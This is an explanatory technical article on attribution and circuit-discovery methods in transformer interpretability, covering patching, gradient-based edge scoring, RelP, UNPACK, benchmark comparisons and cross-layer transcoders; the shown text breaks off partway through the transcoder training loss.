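# Tracing attribution flows and information bottlenecks in transformer models

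## How information moves through a transformer and what attribution measures

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Engineers specify how the network learns but not what it learns, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the resulting computations. Attribution methods try to determine which parts of the network contributed to a given output, and by how much. Finding bottlenecks is a separate problem that is easily confused with attribution. A bottleneck is a place where information the network needs is lost or has to pass through a part with limited capacity.

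In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so a model that reasons its way to the answer must get from the city to the state and then from the state to its capital. A model could also have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences like this. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model uses both routes in parallel. Later papers have reused the example. *ADAG* (2026), a system for automatically describing a model's computations, uses the same prompt, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extends the template to 100 prompts, half about US states and half about other countries.

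### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps one vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned in training. Each layer then contains two modules, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each module computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream. The view goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out in full. In slightly simpler notation, the stream after $L$ layers is

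$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the output of the attention module in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of the MLP in that layer.

Because modules only add to the residual stream, layer 3's output is still a term in the sum at layer 30, and layer 30 can use it directly. A later module can cancel an earlier one's output by adding its negative, and some do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents the model as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output can contribute to another's input. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

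The sum also gives the simplest attribution there is. To produce its answer the model takes the final vector at the last position, divides it by a scale factor $\sigma$ that keeps its size in check, and compares it with a learned "unembedding" vector $u_w$ for each vocabulary token $w$. The logit of $w$ is the dot product

$$\pi_w = \frac{u_w \cdot h_L}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[ u_w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( u_w \cdot a_k + u_w \cdot m_k \right) \right]$$

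Each term on the right is an attribution score, which measures how much one part of the computation contributed to a chosen output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the method direct logit attribution. Its scores add up to the logit they explain, a property known as conservation. A logit has no absolute scale, because adding 5 to every token's logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often explain the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento", to find what favoured one answer over the other.

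$\sigma$ depends on the whole final vector, so removing one term rescales all the others. The decomposition is this simple only if we treat $\sigma$ as a constant.

### What attention and MLPs each do

The last word of the prompt is "is", and the model must produce "Austin" from the vector at that position. The embedding of "is" contains nothing about Dallas. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so any information about Dallas at the final position must have come through attention.

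An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. For a head at position $t$, the update to the residual stream is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s} \, W_O W_V \, h_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left( \frac{(W_Q h_t) \cdot (W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \right)$$

The weights $A_{t,s}$ are positive and sum to one over the positions $s \le t$; in these models no position can draw on later ones. The weights are computed using the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$, which form the "QK" part and determine which positions the head attends to. The value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ form the "OV" part, which determines what the head copies from those positions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the split with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later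 reaches the word "Aunt" again. The QK part matches the second "Aunt" with the first, so that the head attends to "Sally", and the OV part copies "Sally" to the current position.

Plotting the attention weights $A_{t,s}$ shows which words a head attended to. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that the OV half of the head is opaque, because the vector it moves is a dense list of numbers whose individual entries need not correspond to anything a person can name. For example, a high weight from "is" to "Dallas" would show that something moved, but not whether it was the city's name, its state, or the fact that it is a city.

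An MLP works within one position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size:

$$m = W_2 \, \phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

An MLP applies the same function at every position, without access to other positions. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts, while attention mostly routes and combines. For the Dallas prompt, one plausible hypothesis is that an MLP at the word "Dallas" adds "Texas" to the residual stream there, an attention head moves "Texas" to the final position, and a later MLP combines it with "capital" to favour "Austin". Testing this hypothesis requires changing something inside the model.

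### Ablation, and two meanings of "effect"

In ablation, experimenters replace an internal value with an uninformative one and measure how the output changes. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another real input. A zero can put later layers in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and then the change in output reflects the unusual input as much as the component's importance. Resampled values avoid most of this problem but are noisy, so experimenters average over many draws.

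Ablating one head changes its own term in the logit sum. It may also change the outputs of later layers, because they read from the stream. The direct effect counts only the first change and holds every other component at its original value. The total effect also includes the changes in the rest of the network. The invented figures below show how much the two effects can differ. They are contributions to the "Austin" minus "Sacramento" logit difference, ignoring the scale factor.

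| Component | Intact run | Head A zeroed, all else held fixed | Head A zeroed, later layers recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| All MLPs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Everything else | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Head A has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.6, because head B compensated for 1.4 of the loss. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An MLP at the word "Dallas" has a direct effect of exactly zero, since the model computes its answer only from the last position, but its total effect could be large if a later head moves its output there.

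Compensation of this size does occur in real models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect predicts, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been pushing the top answer down did so less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training, cannot explain this because the model was trained without it.

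*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found a similar mismatch on multiple-choice questions in a larger model of the same family. Across the 45 components with the highest direct effect, total effect was only loosely related to direct effect. The top two by direct effect had much lower total effects, and one head had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads. But the choice of measure mattered little in *Successor Heads* (2023), which studied heads that map an item to the next in a sequence, such as Monday to Tuesday. The figure for that behaviour was 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect under resampling, and 27% by total effect under mean ablation.

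The importance of a head, or of a group of heads, therefore depends on which effect is measured. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sums the direct scores of selected heads but does not treat the sum as the effect of intervening on them, because the final normalisation and downstream interactions can both be nonlinear.

### Activation patching

Ablating a component removes everything it carries, so if the answer changes, the component may have carried the state, the request for a capital, or the fact that the text is English. Activation patching is more selective. It copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output.

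Heimersheim and Nanda explain the procedure with landmarks, and the same steps apply to the Dallas prompt. The experimenter picks a second prompt that differs only in having "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", so that the right answer is "Sacramento", then runs it and saves its activations. Next, they run the Dallas prompt, overwrite one activation with its saved Oakland counterpart, and see how far the output moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento". They repeat this for each layer and position. If the patch shifts the answer at the city's name in early layers but only at the final word in late ones, the relevant information must have moved from the name to the final word somewhere in between.

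The experiment can only find components whose values differ between the two prompts. The answer to both prompts is a state capital, so a component that only represents "the answer should be a capital" has much the same value in both runs, and patching it has little effect. One could find that component by keeping Dallas in both prompts and changing what is requested.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying from the altered run into the clean one, called noising, tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the clean run into the altered one, called denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can disagree completely. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the output needs only one of them, restoring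 either is enough, and corrupting just one has no effect. The Dallas prompt may partly fit this second case, because it has both a two-step route and a shortcut.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result comparing patching with weight ablation. Whether patching a component flips the output depends on how much its signal differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on the signal's absolute level and on what the remaining components supply. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other. When several components carry the same signal redundantly, patching any one of them can flip the answer while deleting any one of them leaves it unchanged, so either method alone gives an incomplete account.

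### Why researchers look for features

Heads and MLPs are large units, so we can know that the MLP in layer 12 matters for "Austin" and still know little about what it computed. Examining its individual neurons usually doesn't help much, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If a model gives each concept its own direction, and only a few concepts are active at once, they interfere with each other only slightly. However, every neuron then overlaps with many of these directions, so its activity mixes them. Interpreting single coordinates is even less justified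 in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture makes one axis more meaningful than another.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units that are active on a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of Texas. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder breaks down a computation in a similar way, using a small number of active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders because a sparse-autoencoder feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace one feature to another through an MLP. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which map a single computation and use transcoder-style features as nodes.

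Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. They also warn against assuming that a feature that works is the only one. For example, a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

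### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Even a perfect set of attribution scores would not show where information is lost. The residual stream at "Dallas" may well encode that the city has a football team. That fact does not contribute to the answer "Austin", so its attribution score should be near zero, even though the information is present and the model could use it for another prompt. Bottleneck studies start from the information that is present, or that could get through, and they use "bottleneck" in three senses.

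- **Capacity limit:** the channel is too small to carry more, as a postcard has room for only so many words.
- **Information loss:** something present before a point cannot be recovered after it, as nobody can tell from a black-and-white photocopy which lines on the original map were red.
- **Causal concentration:** changing one narrow place has most of the effect on the output, as one main switch turns off every light in a house.

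The Dallas prompt illustrates the difference between a capacity limit, a loss of information and a concentrated effect. The heads that write to the final position can together carry only a limited amount of information on any prompt, which is a capacity limit. If they pass on "Texas" but not "Dallas", information about the city is lost at the final position, though the model can still name the capital from there. The standard measure of such a loss is mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. If overwriting one vector changes the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the effect is concentrated in that vector, even if it has spare capacity and has lost no information.

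## Scoring components and the connections between them

Activation patching tests one component per run, but a circuit also includes the edges between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that is a standard test subject in this field. Most scoring methods try to estimate the effect of patching each edge without running the model once per edge.

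The estimates can disagree even on a very simple function. Suppose that either of the two routes to "Austin", through Texas or by the memorised shortcut, is enough on its own. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their strengths, and let the output be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

Both strengths equal 1 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on an uninformative baseline, so the output rises from 0 on the baseline to 1 on the prompt. The methods below attribute either 0 or 0.5 of this rise to each route, depending on what they hold fixed.

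### Patching one edge at a time

Edge patching is activation patching with a narrower target. Only component $v$ receives component $u$'s output from the altered, or corrupted, prompt $s'$, and every other component still receives the value from the clean prompt $s$. If $M$ measures the behaviour, for example as the "Austin" minus "Sacramento" logit difference, the edge's score is the drop in $M$:

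$$c(u \to v) = M(s) - M\big(s \mid z_u \to z'_u \text{ at } v\big)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s clean and corrupted outputs. A positive score means the edge supports the answer. Each edge needs its own forward pass, so scoring every edge in GPT-2 small takes more than 32,000 passes for one pair of prompts.

In the toy example, setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves the output at 1 because $x_2$ is enough, and vice versa. Both inputs therefore score 0, although removing them together lowers the output by 1. The scores correctly measure the effect of removing each input alone, but they don't show that neither input matters. Patching combinations would reveal the redundancy, but $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets, so testing them all is impractical when $n$ is large.

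### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient $\nabla_v M(s)$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes as the input to $v$ changes, and one backward pass computes it for every $v$ at once. EAP multiplies this rate by the size of the change:

$$c_{\text{EAP}}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M(s)$$

The whole calculation takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass on the clean prompt, however many edges the model has.

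EAP extrapolates linearly from the clean prompt, so it goes wrong where the model's response is nonlinear. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the toy function is flat, so both gradients are zero and both inputs score 0. Patching gives the same scores here, but only by coincidence, because EAP measures the effect of a tiny change. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$ the two methods disagree. Patching $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by the full 1, since no other input can supply it, while EAP still gives $x_1$ a score of 0. The first case is redundancy and the second is saturation, and in both cases EAP gives $x_1$ the same score as an irrelevant input.

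Hanna and colleagues point out a case where this failure is total. Researchers sometimes measure the effect of a patch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how far the patched model's predictions have moved from its normal ones. The divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched prompt, so its gradient is also zero, and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

### Integrated gradients

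Their remedy, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, an older method for attributing an output to input features. Instead of taking the gradient only at the clean prompt, EAP-IG averages it over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $e$ for the clean prompt and $e'$ for the corrupted one:

$$c_{\text{EAP-IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left( e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e') \right)$$

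As written, this requires one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, plus one forward and one backward pass at each of the $m$ points, the last of which is the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues found $m = 5$ sufficient, for a total of six forward passes and five backward passes.

In the toy example, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each input is 1 until they reach 0.5, where their sum reaches the ceiling, and 0 after that. Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the total change of 1, so conservation holds. If we average the gradient over only five points, it is 1 at two of them, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8.

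The 0.5 is an input's share of the change in output between the baseline and the prompt when both inputs move in step. Removing one input from this function never lowers the output by 0.5. The shares also depend on the path. If $x_1$ rises to 1 before $x_2$ starts to move, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, and conservation still holds. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such score depends on choices such as the reference point and the path, and that a score means little unless its user reports them.

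When integrated gradients scores a model's inputs, the scores sum to the total change in output, but this guarantee weakens for internal components. EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path, then multiplies by the whole change in $u$'s output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this approximation is reasonable only if the output changes at a fairly steady rate along the path. Conductance, an exact version, weights each gradient by the change at that step, but recent benchmarks do not use it. Another variant interpolates the internal activations instead of the prompt's embeddings, which takes more computation as the number of layers grows. It can also bring back the original problem. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in different layers, $x_1$ moves while $x_2$ stays at 1, so the output never changes and $x_1$ scores 0.

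Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, and better on many tasks. Exact patching sometimes beat both. They also found that a large overlap with a circuit researchers had found by hand does not guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. EAP's circuits had looked good in earlier work because of this kind of overlap.

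### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, returns to EAP's cost of two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of the calculation and replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backward through a network under a fixed rule for each kind of layer:

$$c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (z_n - z'_n)^\top \rho_n$$

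where $n$ is a component. The rules for a transformer turn most of its nonlinear steps into multiplications by a constant. The forward pass doesn't change, only the backward pass.

| Operation | Ordinary computation | RelP's treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / \sigma(x)$ | Hold the scale $\sigma$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_s A_{t,s} v_s$ | Hold the weights $A_{t,s}$ constant |
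| Activation function | $x \cdot \Phi(x)$ | Hold the gate $\Phi(x)$ constant |
| Product of two signals | $g \cdot u$ | Halve the gradient |

The halving in the last row prevents double counting. Many current models multiply two signals together inside each MLP. Take $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, whose product is 6. The gradient for $g$ is 3, and multiplying it by $g$ gives 6. The same calculation for $u$ gives 6, so the two signals together receive a credit of 12 for an output of 6. Halving gives each signal 3, for a total of 6. Arora, Wu and colleagues prove that, with the other nonlinearities frozen, this rule conserves the total exactly without averaging over a path.

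RelP has no rule for the toy function's ceiling, but its rule for activation functions can be applied to it. The inputs sum to 2 and the output is 1, so the function multiplied the sum by one half. Holding that factor constant gives each input a score of 0.5, the same as integrated gradients, and takes a single backward pass. Each score measures how much of the output came through that input, given the factor the model actually applied.

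The agreement depends on the baseline being zero. If the reference values are 0.8 instead, the output is 1 on both the prompt and the reference, so there is no difference to explain, and integrated gradients gives each input 0. RelP gives each input $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Its conservation applies to the output itself, but researchers studying circuits usually want to explain the difference between two real prompts.

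Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification, the most studied task in this field. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". They used 100 pairs of prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, and measured how well each faster method's scores correlated with those from activation patching. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the plain gradient method reached a correlation of 0.006, no better than guessing, while RelP reached 0.956. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, where normalisation makes the linear estimate less accurate, but its gains on attention outputs were smaller.

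In the toy example, patching gives 0 and RelP gives 0.5, so that close correlation on one task doesn't show that RelP will agree with patching where a model has redundant routes. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, RelP's circuits in a 70-million-parameter model preserved behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. Researchers have since applied RelP to individual neurons.

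### Tracing whole routes

An edge score covers one step, but an explanation of the output "Austin" should follow the information from "Dallas" to the last word. The earliest methods for doing this used only attention. Attention rollout, from 2020, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, so if "is" attends to "state" in one layer and "state" attended to "Dallas" in the layer before, "Dallas" gets a share of the credit. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) points out that rollout ignores the size of the vectors that attention moves and everything the MLPs do.

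Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) includes the vectors and the MLPs. It works backward through the residual stream and keeps an edge between two components if the first one's output closely resembles the vector that the second receives. It needs neither a corrupted prompt nor gradients. But a vector can make up much of a component's input without affecting what the component does. The resulting token scores are also never negative and don't depend on which answer we want to explain.

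**UNPACK**, from May 2026, does start from a chosen answer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, observe that attention heads and MLPs have the same form. Each computes selection weights and uses them to add up a set of values. In a head, the weights are the attention weights and the values come from earlier positions. In an MLP, the weights are the neurons' activations and each neuron has a fixed output vector as its value. UNPACK holds all these selections at their forward-pass values and passes credit backward from the answer's logit. If a component has received credit $I$, its $i$-th entry (a position or a neuron) gets

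$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{w_i \, \langle U_i, d \rangle}{\sum_k w_k \, \langle U_k, d \rangle}$$

where $w_i$ is the selection weight, $U_i$ is the value, and $d$ is the direction of the output that the credit is for. Each entry then divides its credit among the earlier components that built it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. A head's credit goes back along three branches, for its queries, keys and values, with a third of the credit on each. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the input tokens. It takes a single forward pass and no backward pass, though computing the scores between components adds work that grows with the square of the number of layers.

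In the toy example, each input contributes 1 to a sum of 2, so a proportional split gives each 0.5. The calculation uses no baseline, and the result describes how the model built this output but does not predict the effect of removing an input.

Proportional splitting becomes unstable when contributions cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, so their shares are 10 and −9 times the incoming credit. UNPACK prevents this by keeping the denominator's magnitude at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 15.2 here. The shares become 0.66 and −0.59, which add up to 0.07, so most of the credit is lost. Credit is therefore not conserved wherever contributions cancel substantially.

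Chen and colleagues ran three checks:

- **Strength of connections.** They scored how strongly each component feeds later attention modules and MLPs, then removed its signal from one of the two types and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within layers, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.96 across five models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores in this check measure the strength of connections, and they are separate from the credit that UNPACK passes backward.
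- **Known routes.** Earlier researchers had used patching to map a circuit of 26 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. One group of heads suppresses the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK found the suppressing heads on the query branch in every case, with a median rank of 1. On the key branch they appeared in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10.
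- **Input tokens.** They deleted tokens from 300 sentences, either the highest-scoring first or the lowest-scoring first, and measured the area between the two curves of the answer's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085, Information Flow Routes 0.084, a method from the same family as RelP 0.066, and a random order −0.001.

The token test is weak because Information Flow Routes does almost as well as UNPACK without taking the answer into account. Another experiment in the same paper distinguishes the two methods. In sentences where no name repeats, Information Flow Routes gave a name 7.2% of the credit both for predicting that name and for predicting an unrelated one. UNPACK gave it 23.9% and 8.7%, respectively.

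The route test also left out the first layer, because its components receive high credit on every prompt, and including them worsens some of the ranks. When Chen and colleagues switched to similar prompts without a repeated name, the heads of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer components appeared about as often as before. They conclude that these components act like a constant offset, which contributes to the answer without being specific to the task. Discovering this required a second set of prompts, so UNPACK is only partly independent of corrupted prompts.

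**Layer-wise Integrated Gradients**, or LIG, from June 2026, stays within one layer and scores the attention module and the MLP separately. Integrated gradients needs a single number to explain, but a module outputs a vector. Suzuki and colleagues use the distance that the vector has moved from its baseline value. For head $h$ at position $j$, with output $u_{j,h}$, that is

$$\mathcal{A}_{j,h}(\alpha) = \lVert u_{j,h}(\alpha) - u_{j,h}(0) \rVert_2$$

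where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Integrated gradients divides the final distance among the input tokens, and rescaling makes the shares $\tilde{A}_{i,j,h}$ sum to 1. The same procedure at the MLP boundary, which in their definition includes the MLP and the step that combines the heads, gives each head a share $\tilde{B}_{h,j}$ of the layer's output. Multiplying along each path and adding over heads gives token $i$'s contribution to position $j$:

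$$C_{i,j} = \sum_h \tilde{A}_{i,j,h} \, \tilde{B}_{h,j}$$

If the decomposition is sound, $C$ should match the result of applying integrated gradients to the whole layer at once. Suzuki and colleagues measured the distance between the two on 1,700 sentences in BERT-base, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. With each position's own embedding as the baseline for all tokens, the lowest average distance was 0.214. With a baseline of zeros, it was 0.769. For scale, two vectors that give all the credit to two different tokens are 1.41 apart. Changing the MLP step's baseline changed the distance by at most about 0.001, so nearly all the variation came from the attention step.

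Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across baselines, because changing the baseline also changes the quantity being matched. Another reason for caution about the 0.214 is that a token serving as its own baseline contributes zero to itself by construction in both calculations, which removes one place where they could disagree. With an estimate of that contribution put back, the best distance was 0.784. The test measures whether two attributions agree, without intervening on the model.

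### Why token position matters

An edge exists at every token position, and many automatic methods sum its scores over all positions before ranking it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this can cause. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and drops out of the circuit, though it may be the most important edge at both positions. An edge that scores 1.5 at two positions ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position, so small effects at many positions can displace a large effect at one.

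Both problems are common in practice. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with and without cancellation between positions. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% for rankings from different samples of the data. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their method scores each position separately and adds edges that cross positions, which standard EAP leaves out. For a head at position $t$ that reads from an earlier position, they replace one key, query or value with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output exactly, and multiply the change by the gradient:

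$$c = (z_h - z_h^{*})^\top \, \nabla_{z_h} M$$

where $z_h^{*}$ is the recomputed output. On a task about completing a range of years, the resulting circuits matched the faithfulness of position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The drawback is that positions must correspond across prompts. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues label spans by their role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, and they found that a language model can do the labelling about as well as people.

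### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare scoring methods by the circuits they produce. The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from each method's scores, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. Circuit faithfulness is then

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

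where $M(\varnothing)$ is the result with every edge corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model on this measure. One summary score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. The table shows CMD for Llama 3.1 8B, with RelP's results from Arora, Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science (easy) | Science (hard) | Mean |
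|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

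Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across all the models in the benchmark. On Llama, plain EAP does as well as any other method, and RelP's large advantage in matching patching scores does not produce better circuits. Information Flow Routes does worse than random on two of the five tasks.

Exact edge patching doesn't always score better than the faster methods that approximate it. On indirect object identification, where lower scores are better, it has the best score in GPT-2 small (0.02), but in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 it scores 0.49, while EAP-IG scores 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, while building a circuit removes thousands at once. The toy example shows how testing edges alone can mislead. Patching gives both inputs a score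 of zero, so a circuit built from those scores could leave out both and lose the whole output.

Most researchers select edges from the scores with a greedy search that starts from the output. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced this search with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The resulting circuits had much higher totals but were barely more faithful, which suggests that the weak point is the scores rather than the search. Some edges' scores even change sign between samples of the data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out unstable components worked particularly well in the wider competition.

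The leading method as of September 2026, from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns its scores by training. Every edge's score starts at zero. Each training step draws a random circuit size $k$, softly keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges, blends the rest towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Training therefore involves removing many edges at once, and the final scores give an order in which to add edges. In the toy example, either input alone preserves the full output, so the method has no basis for ranking one above the other.

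Matryoshka Attribution averages 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These figures are areas under the faithfulness curve, the benchmark's other summary score, for which higher is better. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, which can happen when they leave out components that work against that answer. The paper itself criticises this measure because it has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. It proposes an alternative that counts how often a circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, Matryoshka Attribution beats integrated gradients or comes close behind it, depending on the units scored.

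## Building an attribution graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are features instead of whole heads and MLPs, so a graph for the Dallas prompt can contain a node for "Texas". The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, which a team at Anthropic published in March 2025. The team trains a sparse substitute for the model's MLPs, fits it to a single prompt, and computes the direct effect of each feature on every later one. They then prune the graph and group and label the remaining nodes.

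### Training a cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of the original MLP there. The features' activations $a^{\ell}$ and the CLT's reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

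$$a^{\ell} = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ holds one direction per feature, and a feature responds to how strongly the residual stream points in that direction. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features in layer $\ell'$ add to the MLP output in layer $\ell$. A layer-3 feature therefore has a separate output vector for layer 3 and each later layer. If the model strengthens a "Texas" signal in ten successive layers, a single CLT feature can account for all ten contributions.

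Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left( c \, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^{\ell} \right)$$

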